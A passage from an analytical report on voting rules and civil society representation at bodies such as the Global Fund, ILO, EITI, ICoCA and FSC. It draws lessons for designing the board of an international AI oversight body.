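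The board can also decide without a meeting, in which case a motion passes unless four members of one group object, so civil society again needs one ally to block one. Motions to refuse funding have a different default. Between meetings, the chair and vice-chair can act together on urgent matters, and if they disagree, the chair decides. They must notify the board immediately and explain the urgency. Neither has a vote, but the two offices alternate between donors and implementers every three years, so civil society can get a share of emergency power that its seats don't provide. The Global Fund's *Board* page lists Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, as chair from October 2026. The vice-chair is Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who has a background in civil society and has worked in the communities' delegation.

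### Votes that are not random

The coin-toss figures don't predict how often a board will pass motions. The Global Fund's board would pass 2.95% of motions under random voting, yet it approves billions of dollars in grants, because its members mostly want the same thing and settle their differences before a vote. The UN Security Council has similar scores. With five vetoes and its original threshold of seven votes out of eleven, it would have passed 2.8% of motions under random voting, and with the present threshold of nine out of fifteen it would pass 2.6%. Coleman found that the original structure nearly immobilised the Council and that enlargement reduced its power to act still further. He also said that his analysis gave no basis for predicting behaviour, though it could feed into predictions.

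Leech defends the assumption that every voting outcome is equally likely by saying that it describes rights. Each member is free to vote either way, and the assumption separates what the rules allow from what members want. That is fair, but a negotiator also needs to know what will happen in practice, where correlation between votes can overturn the result.

In the Fund's implementer group, civil society's power depends heavily on how the other members vote. If the three civil society members always vote together and the seven developing-country members each vote by coin toss, the civil society bloc could defeat the motion in 63 of the 65 combinations of votes that pass it, a power to prevent of 97%. If the seven countries also always vote together, they have the seven votes the group needs to pass a motion, and civil society's power to prevent falls to zero, even though the bylaws and seats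 are the same.

Reality lies between the two, and a slightly better model helps estimate where. It assumes that each country supports a motion with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, at least one country joins a united civil society "no" vote 99% of the time. At 80%, that falls to 79%, and at 90% to only 52%. Most motions that reach a board have been through committees and already have wide support, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. If countries coordinated, the figures would be lower still.

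The seven developing-country seats are also less uniform than that label suggests. In December 2026 their representatives included ministers from Nigeria and South Africa, but also a consultant working with the Pan American Health Organization and a health programme manager at the Wan Smolbag Theatre, an NGO in Vanuatu. Someone from an NGO may be an easier ally for the NGO seats than a finance-minded minister.

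Evidence on whether the measures work in general is mixed. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the random-vote assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Under random voting, the chance of casting the decisive vote shrinks with the square root of the electorate, so a hundred times more voters cuts it to a tenth. In the real data it shrank roughly in proportion to the electorate, so a hundred times more voters would cut it to about a hundredth. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment in which people holding blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power that participants turned out to have, but participants' shares of the votes did not.

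The two findings are compatible because mass elections have millions of voters with shared loyalties, while the experiment deliberately removed such loyalties. A real board of 20 has elements of both. The indices are better than seat counts for comparing draft rules, but they poorly predict how often any member will win.

Counting the allies a group needs to stop a motion, and identifying who they could plausibly be, is cruder than calculating an index but may be more useful in a charter negotiation. A civil society group that needs one ally among seven governments is in a strong position if those governments often disagree, but has little hope if they all depend on the same country for their AI chips and vote accordingly.

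### Civil society seats in other health institutions

The Fund is unusually generous to civil society. Kates, Michaud and Isbell (2022), in *Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund*, compared 14 global health and related institutions for the health research group KFF, using governing documents and interviews with 22 people who knew how the boards worked. Only six of the 14 reserved board seats for civil society, with shares of 3.5% to 15%, and five of them gave those seats a vote.

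The Global Fund, the Stop TB Partnership, the Global Partnership for Education and Unitaid (which works on access to medicines and tests) each reserved 15% of voting seats for civil society. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reserved 3.5%, a single seat on a board of 28. If all 28 members voted and a two-thirds majority were required, the civil society member would need nine allies to block a motion. UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV, had five NGO representatives, who made up 13% of its board but could not vote.

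NGOs have more influence at UNAIDS than their lack of a vote suggests, so it would be a mistake to rank it last on that basis. Kates and colleagues quote its terms of reference, under which the NGOs take a full part in practice although they have no formal right to decide. The NGO delegation also has a seat on the bureau that plans board meetings and handles business between them. Five people who help set the agenda may well achieve more than one person with one of 28 votes. Civil society is more clearly weak at the World Health Organization. More than 200 non-state organisations have official relations with it, but their speakers at its annual assembly can make only brief remarks on an agenda they did not write, and governments have often negotiated the decision beforehand.

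Business held more voting seats than civil society on comparable boards. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* (Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée, 2018) classified the 274 members of 18 partnerships' governing bodies, using documents from late 2017. On average, NGOs and affected communities had 10.3% of the voting seats, compared with 23.7% for the private sector and 14.9% for academic and research institutes. Only seven of the 274 members represented patients or affected communities, and about three quarters of the civil society members came from international NGOs that carried out the partnerships' programmes.

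The averages don't show that business held its largest share of board seats in partnerships that developed products. It held 57% of the seats at the TB Alliance and 50% at the Medicines for Malaria Venture, which both develop drugs, but 5% at the Global Fund, which mostly pays for treatment and prevention. An AI evaluation body would depend on companies for access to models, as drug partnerships depend on them for compounds, so its drafters should expect pressure for a business share closer to the TB Alliance's than the Global Fund's.

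Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée caution that seats are not evidence of influence. Their percentages don't show formal power either, because that also depends on each board's voting threshold. Members with a quarter of the votes can block any decision on most boards that require a four-fifths majority, but they can't block any if two thirds is enough.

### From votes to influence

The Fund's founders hoped that giving non-state groups a say on the board would bring in new money to fight the three diseases, according to *The Global Fund* (Clinton, 2014). But representatives of the affected communities did not get full voting rights until 2004, two years after the Fund began.

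People who know the board believe the votes made a difference. Interviewees told Kates and colleagues that the number of votes needed to block a decision was a key reason why civil society is especially influential there, and several described the Fund's civil society delegations as mature enough to have real influence. Many of these interviewees had held such seats, which may have inclined them to see their work as effective. Kates herself is now an alternate for the private foundations' seat on the Fund's board. Still, the interviewees' explanation is specific and consistent with the voting rule.

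The best attempt at an independent test found much less influence. *Participation Equals Influence?* used a database of more than 900 successful and unsuccessful grant applications from 2002 to 2010. The reasoning was that if board seats bring influence, a country should receive larger grants when the board includes a non-state member that publicly names the country as a priority and gives it more of the member's own resources than when that member is off the board. The preferences of non-state members had little effect on where the money went.

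That result matters, but it covers only one kind of influence. An independent expert panel reviews the Fund's grant applications and makes recommendations to the board, so members may have little room to steer money towards a favourite country, and a good civil society representative might not try. The test also covers all five non-state seats, including those for business and foundations. If anything, the finding is reassuring about capture, because NGOs had votes and did not divert the grants.

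Influence over the Fund's policies looks more plausible. In 2007 the board decided that countries should routinely nominate both a government and a non-government body to receive and manage grants (Brieger 2007, *Civil Society, Private Sector and the Global Fund*). The decision clearly benefited NGOs, but Brieger's account doesn't establish that their board members brought it about. The Fund also adopted a strategy on sexual orientation and gender identities, which concerns groups that many governments would rather not discuss. *Partnership, sex, and marginalization* credits a strong commitment to participation and consultation during its development. That suggests influence through argument and drafting, which doesn't require a vote. Having a vote may have helped to get the argument a hearing, but we can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the argument in this case.

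The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) shows how the delegation worked over three days in Geneva in July. The board approved a new framework for the risks the Fund is willing to take. The delegation was pleased that the framework's definition of programme risk included community systems and human rights, but it had wanted more explicit recognition of civil society's part in managing those risks. On a plan to redesign how the Fund evaluates its own work, the delegation worried about accountability and regretted that the board had not heard from the expert review panel. Other constituencies shared the concern about independence, and the board sent the plan back for revision without a decision. The delegation got some of what it wanted, mostly when others wanted it too, as one would expect of a group that always needs one more ally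 to veto a decision.

NGOs at the Fund also have leverage that civil society on an AI body would lack. They run clinics and outreach programmes with the Fund's grants and lobby donor governments to pay for them. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée found that running projects, advocacy and fundraising seemed to be civil society's main role across the 18 partnerships. An AI oversight body would not need NGOs to deliver its services, so their influence would depend more on the voting rule.

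Holding a seat is also hard work. Kates and colleagues heard the same complaints from many interviewees. There is a lot of board material to read, and civil society members, unlike ministries and large foundations, typically have no staff to digest it. Many members are unpaid. The role is hard to learn and turnover is constant, so people leave just as they become proficient. The communities' member at the Fund nominally speaks for people with three different diseases on several continents. Much of the real work happens in committees, so a member who can't attend them reaches the board after the main choices have been made. All six institutions with civil society seats also require civil society places on their main governance committees, a sensible rule for any AI body to copy.

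Money for staff helps members use their seats. UNAIDS pays for an office that coordinates its NGO delegation and its contacts with wider civil society, and a donor-funded bureau in Addis Ababa supports the African members of the Global Fund's board. Members of an AI body would need staff even more, because their papers would include technical evaluation reports.

### The argument over Africa's seats

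The clearest recent dispute over the Fund's seats is between groups of poorer countries and everybody else, including the NGOs. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* that the two African government constituencies cover 47 countries and 71% of the Fund's allocations but have 10% of the votes. Those countries account for 95% of malaria deaths and 60% of HIV deaths worldwide. Nalugala and colleagues argue that those most affected by a policy should have a proportionate say in it, and that programmes work better when governments feel they own them. The African Constituencies have asked for at least one more voting seat.

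Supporters raised the idea of an extra seat in 2014 and again, outside formal meetings, between October 2023 and July 2024, but it never reached the board as a formal proposal. Nalugala and colleagues report that donors and civil society members were both lukewarm, spoke of the board's "balance", and suggested that the African members should make better use of the seats they had. They attribute this response to vested interests, because donors want control of the money and NGOs care about who receives it. Nalugala and colleagues advocate for the extra seat, so their account of other people's motives calls for some caution.

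The arithmetic does not support the worry about balance, at least if only one seat is added. The two groups vote separately, so donors would still need seven of their own ten votes if an eighth developing-country member joined. The implementer group would grow to eleven, where a motion would need eight votes and four members could still block it. Civil society's share of the whole board would fall from 15% to 14.3%, but its three members would still need only one ally to block a motion, and could find it among eight countries instead of seven. The African governments would gain a good deal. They need two allies to block a motion with their current two seats, but with three seats they would need only one, as civil society does now.

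With two extra seats, making a group of twelve, a motion would still need eight votes, but blocking it would take five, so civil society would need two allies. One added seat can leave a group's chances of blocking a motion unchanged and the next can halve them, only because the two-thirds threshold is rounded up to a whole number of votes. Negotiators should calculate these effects for every board size under discussion before they agree to enlarge the board.

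The first extra seat would also make it somewhat harder for the board to act, because the chance that the implementer group passes a motion under random voting would fall from 17.2% to 11.3%.

The episode suggests that civil society votes do not always favour the people most affected. NGO members, who vote partly on behalf of people with HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, helped to weaken support for a proposal from the governments of the countries where most of the deaths occur. They may have had good reasons, since some governments treat patients from marginalised groups badly. But an AI body would face the same question if it seated mostly Western NGOs and a region with many users and few laboratories then asked for more votes.

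The argument over the board's composition continued at the July 2026 meeting, where several implementing countries called for a broader review. The board can amend its bylaws at any time, subject to approval by the Swiss authority that supervises foundations. The bylaws set no special majority for amendments, so the ordinary voting rule also applies to changes in the seats. The three civil society members therefore need only one ally to block any amendment that would weaken them, a protection that civil society did not have at the Global Partnership on AI.

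## Tripartite boards of governments, industry and labour or civil society

Non-state members hold a quarter of the votes at the Global Fund and half at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that writes labour treaties. Employers' organisations and trade unions split that half equally. The ILO is more than a century old and has the longest record of states sharing votes with non-state members. Unions are the only part of civil society that votes there, though the ILO can consult other NGOs.

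### How the ILO makes a rule

Each of the ILO's 187 member states may send four voting delegates to the annual International Labour Conference. Two represent the government, one the country's employers and one its workers. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), every delegate votes individually, so a German union delegate can vote against the German government and alongside union delegates from Brazil and Kenya. In practice, the employers of all countries work as one group and the workers as another, each with its own spokesperson.

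Governments nominate all four of their country's delegates, which could tempt them to choose a compliant trade unionist. The constitution requires them to agree each non-government choice with the country's most representative employers' or workers' organisations, and the Conference can refuse an improperly chosen delegate by a two-thirds vote. If a government names only one of its two non-government delegates, that person may speak but not vote, so a government gains nothing by sending an employer delegate without a worker delegate.

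Between Conferences, a Governing Body of 56 runs the organisation, with 28 seats for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. Ten of the government seats go to states "of chief industrial importance", including the United States and China, and the other governments' delegates elect the remaining 18. The employer and worker delegates each elect their own members. This guarantees powerful states a place without giving them extra votes or a veto, and an AI body that needs both the United States and China could copy it.

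A new treaty, which the ILO calls a convention, goes through four steps:

1. The Governing Body puts the subject on the Conference's agenda.
2. A committee of government, employer and worker delegates negotiates a text, usually over two annual sessions.
3. The full Conference votes on the text, which needs two thirds of the votes cast.
4. Each state decides for itself whether to ratify the convention, which binds only the states that do.

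Governments share the power to write rules and accept being outvoted largely because each can still decide, through ratification, whether a rule applies to it. Even Convention 87 on freedom of association, one of the ILO's most important treaties, has 157 of a possible 187 ratifications, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* (2026).

The ILO then checks whether states keep their promises, in a process that the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes in detail. The Governing Body appoints the 20 members of a Committee of Experts in a personal capacity. They read governments' reports along with comments from unions and employers, and publish their findings. The Conference's Committee on the Application of Standards, made up of governments, employers and workers, then selects some of the serious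 cases and discusses each in public with the government concerned. The Committee of Experts resembles a panel of safety experts that an AI body might appoint, and the Conference committee resembles that body's voting board.

### What a quarter of the votes can stop

A united employers' group holds 25% of the votes, as does a united workers' group, and neither can block a convention alone. If all 748 possible delegates vote, a convention needs 499 votes in favour, so 250 votes against will defeat it. The 187 employers would need 63 more votes, which both delegates from 32 governments could provide. An ordinary motion needs only a simple majority, so the employers would need 187 more votes to block it. If the workers supported the motion, those votes would have to come from half of all the government delegates. In the Governing Body, the employers would need 14 more votes to block a motion,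 which again means half of the governments if the workers support it.

Abstaining can sometimes defeat a proposal when voting "no" would not. A ballot at the Conference is void unless the votes for and against total at least half the number of delegates attending. In 2005 a convention on work in the fishing industry won 288 votes to 8, but 139 delegates, including most of the employers, abstained. The 296 votes cast were one short of the quorum, so the convention was not adopted. The Conference adopted a new version two years later.

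A group has far more power where the work depends on its cooperation. The ILO's Committee on the Application of Standards can start only once the employers and workers have agreed which countries to discuss. This informal practice gives each group a veto regardless of how many seats it holds, and the employers used theirs in 2012.

### The dispute over the right to strike

Convention 87, which the Conference adopted in 1948, protects the right of workers and employers to form organisations and run them freely, but it never mentions strikes. In 1952 the ILO's new Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights. The employers' spokesman on that committee objected in 1953 that no international instrument authorised ILO bodies to judge national strike laws. *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023), a background report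 by ILO staff, records this objection.

The Committee of Experts gradually went further, suggesting in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach Convention 87 and concluding by 1992 that the convention covers strikes. From 1989 the employers contested both this reading and the experts' authority to make it.

The employers had a reasonable case. They pointed out that the convention does not mention a right to strike, and said that attempts to include one had failed for lack of a majority. They also objected that the experts had built up a detailed body of strike law that no delegate had voted on. An employers' publication estimated that the experts found restrictions on strikes incompatible with the convention in 90 to 98% of the cases they examined. The workers answered that the freedom to organise means little if a union can never strike. They added that the convention lets unions organise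 their "activities", which naturally include strikes, and that no supervisory body can apply a treaty without interpreting it.

At the ILO's 2012 Conference, the employers refused to discuss any Convention 87 case that relied on the experts' reading of the right to strike, and the workers would not accept a list of cases on those terms. The Committee on the Application of Standards ended its session without examining a single country, for the first time since it was set up in 1926. By comparison, it examined 23 country cases in June 2026. The employers' refusal blocked much more than the findings they objected to, because governments that had nothing to do with the strike dispute also escaped scrutiny.

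The employers won a concession in 2013, when the committee noted in its conclusions on every Convention 87 case that it had not addressed the right to strike because the employers did not agree that the convention recognised one. In 2014 the committee failed to adopt conclusions in 19 cases.

The workers then asked the Governing Body to refer the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The employers preferred talks, which they called quicker, cheaper and more inclusive. Among governments, the European, Latin American and industrialised-country groups supported referral, the Asia-Pacific group favoured talks, and the African group wanted to go to the Court only as a last resort.

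At three days of talks in February 2015, employers and workers issued a joint statement recognising a right to take industrial action, and governments stated that freedom of association cannot be fully realised without protecting a right to strike. But the three groups did not settle whether Convention 87 contained that right. The Governing Body shelved the referral, and the committee resumed work by leaving strikes out of its conclusions. This suited the employers better than the workers, and employers continued to block findings on strikes until 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Right to Strike at the International Court of Justice*.

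The workers broke the deadlock by using their right to demand a special meeting. In July 2023 they asked again for a referral, and 36 governments eventually backed them. The employers argued that the request first had to go through a tripartite group that screens the agenda. But the Governing Body's rules oblige its chair to call a special meeting if 16 members, or 12 members of the workers' or employers' group, ask in writing. All 14 worker members signed a request. The ILO had held only three special meetings before, each called at the chair's discretion.

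The employers responded with a similar letter, also signed by all 14 of their members. They wanted the 2024 Conference to begin work on a protocol to Convention 87 that would define the right to strike and its limits. The two routes favoured different sides. A protocol would have needed a two-thirds vote and then ratification by each state, so its failure would have left the right in doubt. A referral needed only a majority of the Governing Body, after which judges would decide. On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted for the referral over the objections of the employers and several governments, as Leiden Law Blog recounts.

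On 21 May 2026 the Court ruled by 10 votes to 4 that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. Mishra (2026), in *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, described the opinion as settling a long-running dispute. The majority reasoned that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of a union's "activities", and that protecting them fits the convention's purpose. It found support in the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which it said it could give "great weight". Judge Tomka, one of the four dissenters, thought the text and drafting history supported the opposite conclusion.

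The opinion does not settle how far the right extends, what conditions a government may attach to it, or whether the Committee of Experts has authority to decide such things. The workers had raised that last question in their original letter, but the Governing Body left it out of its final resolution and the International Court of Justice declined to restore it, so half of the original dispute is still open.

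### How employers and workers reacted

Unions welcomed the opinion. In *Right to strike upheld* (2026), ITUC Asia Pacific called it historic and said that it gave the ILO's supervisory bodies legal clarity. Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, a labour rights organisation, wrote in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* that workers' organisations had waited fourteen years for it, counting from the breakdown in 2012.

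Employers were less enthusiastic about the ruling. *International Court of Justice Recognizes Right to Strike*, by Littler, an American law firm that represents employers, restated their long-held view that the right depends on each country's law and circumstances. It warned that the ruling could put pressure on American companies to follow ILO norms that differ from US law. Because the Court left the scope of the right open, employers can accept the ruling and still contest almost any particular finding. The ILO said that its Governing Body would consider in November 2026 how to follow up the opinion, according to Raja (2026), in *UN*.

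A court answered a question that eleven years of talks at the ILO had not resolved, but its opinion came 34 months after the workers' request. An AI body could accept that delay in a dispute over the meaning of its founding treaty, but not when it needs to know whether a model already on sale breaches a standard. A later section covers quicker ways to settle a failed vote.

### What the ILO produced in the meantime

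The deadlock damaged supervision, but the Conference continued to adopt treaties, with conventions on violence and harassment at work in 2019 and on biological hazards in 2025. By the time of the Court's opinion, it had adopted 192 conventions and 209 non-binding recommendations in total.

The 193rd followed on 12 June 2026, three weeks after the opinion. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, and passed by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The employers had just lost the most bitter dispute in the organisation's recent history, but with only eight votes against the treaty, they clearly did not retaliate by opposing it as a bloc.

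The platform convention matters for AI because algorithms manage much of this work, handing out jobs, setting pay and sometimes cutting off a worker's account. According to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), the treaty calls for transparency about automated systems and a way for workers to have decisions reviewed. *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), from the global union federation IndustriALL, calls the treaty a precedent for the wider debate on AI. It does set a precedent for letting companies and workers vote on rules about algorithms, but it will bind only the states that ratify it.

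On 17 April 2026, after five days of ILO talks, government, employer and union experts from 54 countries adopted conclusions on AI in manufacturing, a sector with almost 500 million workers. The conclusions cover skills, safety at work, workers' rights and the need to negotiate over technological change. The ILO presents them as the first tripartite conclusions on the subject. They are guidance, and their distribution needed the Governing Body's approval. They deal with AI's effects on jobs and offer no way to judge whether a model is safe to release.

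The output suggests that tripartite voting works tolerably well for general standards that both sides expect to live with for decades, but much less well when the body judges a particular country's conduct, where one side has more to lose. A release decision would be closer to judging a country's conduct than to setting a general standard.

### Two boards that seat NGOs

The ILO's non-state members are unions and employers, whose interests in a workplace are fairly easy to identify. Two younger organisations give NGOs the seats that unions hold at the ILO.

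The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) asks governments to publish what they receive from oil, gas and mining companies, and the companies to publish what they pay. The British prime minister Tony Blair announced the idea in 2002, and more than 50 countries now take part. Under the articles of association that accompanied its 2019 Standard, its board has 21 members: a chair, nine from countries, six from companies and investors, and five from civil society organisations. The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a motion needs 13 votes, including those of at least a third of the members from each constituency.

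Every motion on the EITI board needs the votes of at least a third of the five civil society members, which means two, so four of them can block any motion by withholding their votes. Without that rule, the 15 country and company members could outvote civil society every time. Civil society members make up 24% of the board, almost the same share as workers have at the ILO, but they hold a veto that the workers lack.

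The fiercest disputes about EITI's civil society seats have been over who controls them. At the 2016 global conference in Lima, civil society delegates walked out of the members' meeting in a dispute over who had the final say on their constituency's nominees. A constituency's formal veto loses much of its value if other members can influence who casts it.

Each EITI country runs its own scheme through a national group of officials, companies and civil society, so members have also argued about how free NGOs must be in those countries. The board turned Ethiopia away in 2010 because of a restrictive law on NGOs, then admitted it in 2014 despite protests from human rights groups. In 2015 it downgraded Azerbaijan over its treatment of NGOs, and when it suspended the country in March 2017, Azerbaijan left. The board had upheld its principle, but Azerbaijani campaigners lost an international forum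 in which to press their government.

Governments, private security companies and NGOs founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva in 2013 to certify and monitor security companies that sign a code of conduct. It grew out of the outcry over such companies in Iraq, especially after guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Its board has twelve directors, four from each founding group, or "pillar". If the board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs eight votes, and a pillar can block it if all four of its directors are opposed.

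That safeguard matters because governments and companies together have exactly eight votes, so with equal seats alone they could pass any motion over the unanimous opposition of the NGOs. ICoCA and EITI revise their articles from time to time, so anyone borrowing these clauses should use the current wording.

| Body | Civil society's share of votes | Votes needed to pass a motion | Can civil society stop it alone? |
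|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Conference, adopting a convention | 187 of 748 (25%), all held by unions | Two thirds of votes cast | No, it needs 63 allies |
| ILO Governing Body | 14 of 56 (25%), all held by unions | Simple majority | No, it needs 14 allies |
| EITI board | 5 of 21 (24%) | 13, with a third of each constituency | Yes, if four of the five withhold support |
| ICoCA board | 4 of 12 (33%) | 8, unless one pillar is solidly against | Yes, if all four vote "no" |

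The row for the ILO Conference assumes that every possible delegate votes.

The main dispute about civil society's role at ICoCA was whether it should take part at all. Some human rights groups helped to negotiate the code, but the British charity War on Want criticised it as self-regulation that would make the industry look respectable while delaying binding laws. The objection has some force, since companies and governments provide most of the Association's money and far more companies than governments have joined. But the code has much more influence over companies than a purely voluntary scheme would, mainly because of customers and lawmakers. Some governments require it in their security contracts, and Switzerland obliges security companies based there that work abroad to sign it. A company that leaves therefore loses business, which was never true of the employers at the ILO.

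### Who would face the AI developers?

Unions make good counterparts to employers because they have dues-paying members, leaders whom those members can remove, and the ability to stop work. Their votes at the ILO rest on power they already have outside it. No organisation has all three in relation to AI developers, so the drafters of a tripartite AI body would have to combine several groups to form a counterpart.

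Trade unions are the most obvious candidate for the third group of seats. They have members in most countries, and at the ILO they have just negotiated rules on automated management. Their claim to a seat is strong when an AI system allocates shifts or replaces call-centre staff. It is much weaker when the danger is that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, because unions have no special knowledge of that risk or mandate to speak about it.

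AI developers' employees have the kind of leverage that unions have. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they used their leverage to restore a chief executive, and many of them had a financial stake in the company's success. Employees would be valuable as witnesses and whistleblowers, but they would be poor representatives of the people affected by their company's products.

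Consumer associations have members and some experience of testing products, but AI users are scattered, and many people at risk from AI never use it. Digital rights and AI safety NGOs know the subject best, but most have no large membership that could vote their leaders out. The ILO's rule that delegates must come from the "most representative" organisations would not help to choose between them, since it is hard to say whom a research institute with 20 staff represents.

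The most defensible civil society constituency would be built around organisations with real members, such as unions, consumer associations, and patients' and disability groups. It would also include specialist NGOs, which could supply the technical knowledge the others lack. This constituency would be less cohesive than the ILO's workers' group. For example, unions may welcome a rule that slows automation, while consumer groups may want cheaper services. A group divided in this way could not use a veto that requires four votes out of five.

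The developers, by contrast, would be unusually cohesive. The ILO's employers come from 187 countries and every industry, whereas a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI models and could easily agree on a common position. They could also do more damage by refusing to take part. The employers' refusal in 2012 stopped the ILO's country reviews for one year. A similar refusal by the leading developers could prevent an AI body from testing their models at all, because evaluators need access to them.

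An AI body can reduce that danger by giving industry votes on standards without making any step in an evaluation depend on industry's agreement. In particular, developers should not have to approve the list of models to test. Participating states could also follow the Swiss example and make cooperation a condition of selling in their markets. This would help with the ILO's other weakness, that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A model released in a country outside the agreement can still reach users everywhere, but its developer would have a reason to cooperate if it wanted customers in participating states.

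In the strike dispute, the ILO's experts had derived detailed rules from a short, general text over several decades, and the employers never accepted their right to do so. An AI standard that requires "adequate" safeguards would invite the same dispute, with developers complaining that evaluators had invented requirements nobody voted for. The charter should state who may interpret a standard and how a voting member can challenge that interpretation. It should also let a united constituency force a disputed interpretation onto the agenda, as the ILO's workers did in 2023. Governments and companies should find this right much easier to accept than a veto, because it gives no group control over the result.

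## Chambers that must each agree

The EITI and ICoCA give each constituency a veto on a small board. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives its chambers a similar veto, but its membership has no upper limit. It began in 1993, after governments at the Rio Earth Summit had failed to agree on a forest treaty. It sets standards for logging and licenses a label that companies put on timber, paper and furniture. Private auditing firms, called certification bodies, check the forests and factories. The FSC differs a good deal from an AI oversight body, because companies can ignore it if they don't want the label and governments have no chamber in it. But its members vote on dozens of motions at each assembly, and some of the results are available by chamber.

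### How the FSC divides its votes

The highest authority is the General Assembly of all members, which meets at least once every three years. Under the statutes that FSC (2026) publishes, members belong to one of three chambers, each with a third of the voting weight:

- The economic chamber takes in forestry companies, manufacturers, retailers, consultants, certification bodies and state-owned enterprises.
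- The social chamber takes in trade unions, development NGOs, and Indigenous and community organisations.
- The environmental chamber takes in conservation NGOs and researchers with similar interests.

Members from the global North hold half of each chamber's weight and members from the global South hold the other half, however many of each there are. The assembly therefore has six blocs, each with a sixth of the weight. Individuals may hold at most a tenth of a bloc's weight, and organisations hold the rest. The chambers are meant to keep different interests in balance without limiting the number of members, according to the 2014 English version of FSC's *Statutes*. A company that joins takes weight only from other companies in its own bloc.

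Members first look for consensus, which the FSC defines as the absence of sustained opposition. If they vote, a motion has to pass three tests, as FSC (2025) explained in its rules for the latest assembly:

1. In each chamber, members holding more than half of the weight must take part.
2. In each chamber, "yes" votes must make up a simple majority of the weight cast.
3. Across the whole assembly, "yes" votes must make up at least two thirds of the weight cast.

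The FSC's second test sets the smallest blocking minority. Members with half the weight of one chamber, a sixth of the total (16.7%), can stop a motion that everyone else supports, because a tie is not a majority. Any one of the six blocs can therefore stop a motion if all its members vote "no". Opponents spread evenly across the chambers need more than a third of the total weight, enough to make the motion fail the third test. At the Global Fund, where two groups must each agree, the smallest blocking minority is four of the 20 voting members, or 20%.

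These shares assume that everybody votes. Because the FSC calculates weight from the votes cast, low turnout makes blocking easier. If barely half of a chamber takes part, a quarter of its full weight, or about 8% of the assembly's, is enough to stop a motion. Abstentions lower this threshold further because they count towards the quorum but not towards the "yes" and "no" totals.

The third test matters most for motions with moderate support. A motion that wins 60% in every chamber fails because its total is below two thirds. If one chamber gives only a bare majority, the other two have to average about 75% for the total to reach that threshold.

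A boycott achieves little under these rules. If a chamber misses its quorum, the FSC holds a second ballot within two months, and that ballot has no quorum. In 2005, employers helped defeat the ILO's fishing convention by abstaining. The same tactic would have failed at the FSC, where abstentions count toward the quorum.

The FSC's board, which runs the organisation between assemblies, has a less strict version of the rule. Each chamber fills four of the twelve seats. Under the 2014 statutes, a resolution needs seven votes, including at least two from each chamber, so a chamber can block it on its own only if three of its four members withhold support. An AI body could likewise require less agreement for running the organisation than for changing its standards.

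### What the members voted for in Bali

The evidence on capture comes mainly from the FSC assembly that ended in Bali in October 2022. Earthsight, a British campaign group that investigates illegal logging, argued in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* that timber companies had vetoed the most important reforms. It published votes by chamber for the motions it followed. Preferred by Nature, a certification body, gave the figures for the most controversial motion in *Resounding yes motion 37* (2022).

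| Motion | Economic chamber | Environmental chamber | Social chamber | Whole assembly | Result | Result if two thirds overall had been enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37: certify some forests converted after 1994 | 71% | 90% | 86% | About 83% | Passed | Passed |
| 30: track timber volumes through the supply chain | 46% | 90% | About 86% | 74% | Failed | Passed |
| 54: require holders of a trading certificate to handle some certified wood | 26% | 93% | About 88% | 69% | Failed | Passed |
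| 5: review the culture and staff roles at headquarters | 29% | Majority in favour | Majority in favour | 52% | Failed | Failed |
| 34: change the grounds for expelling members | 73% | Majority against | Majority against | At most 58% | Failed | Failed |

The figures marked "about" and "at most" follow from the others, because each chamber counts for a third.

Earthsight's charge holds for motions 30 and 54, which passed the two-thirds test comfortably and fell only in the economic chamber. Motion 30 would have passed if companies with a little over 1% of the assembly's weight had switched sides. Earthsight also calls the defeat of motion 5 a veto, but the other two chambers gave it average support of only about 64%, so it would have failed even without a rule that each chamber must agree.

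Earthsight says Motion 34 would have let the FSC expel the members who had signed a critical open letter in 2021. Companies liked the motion, but the social and environmental chambers rejected it. Their veto made no difference to the result, because a motion that loses in two chambers cannot reach two thirds of the overall vote.

With three equal chambers and a two-thirds threshold, any two chambers that mostly agree can stop the third from getting its way. Only a chamber that stands alone needs a veto, and in Bali that was industry. NGOs and unions fill two of the FSC's three chambers, so their large share of the voting weight protects them. In an AI body made up of governments, developers and civil society, civil society could easily be the chamber that stands alone, for example if governments wanted their national companies' models on the market. It would then need the chamber rule as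 much as the timber companies did.

Motion 37 drew the harshest criticism, and its passage is the hardest to blame on the voting rules. Since 1994 the FSC had refused to certify plantations that a company had created by clearing natural forest after that year. The motion moved the cut-off date to 2020. FSC (2022) argued that the change would give companies a reason to restore millions of hectares and repair the social and environmental harm they had done. The Rainforest Action Network warned that it would let pulp companies with a long record of clearing Indonesian rainforest regain the FSC label. Earthsight adds that the pulp and paper lobby had sought the change for years.

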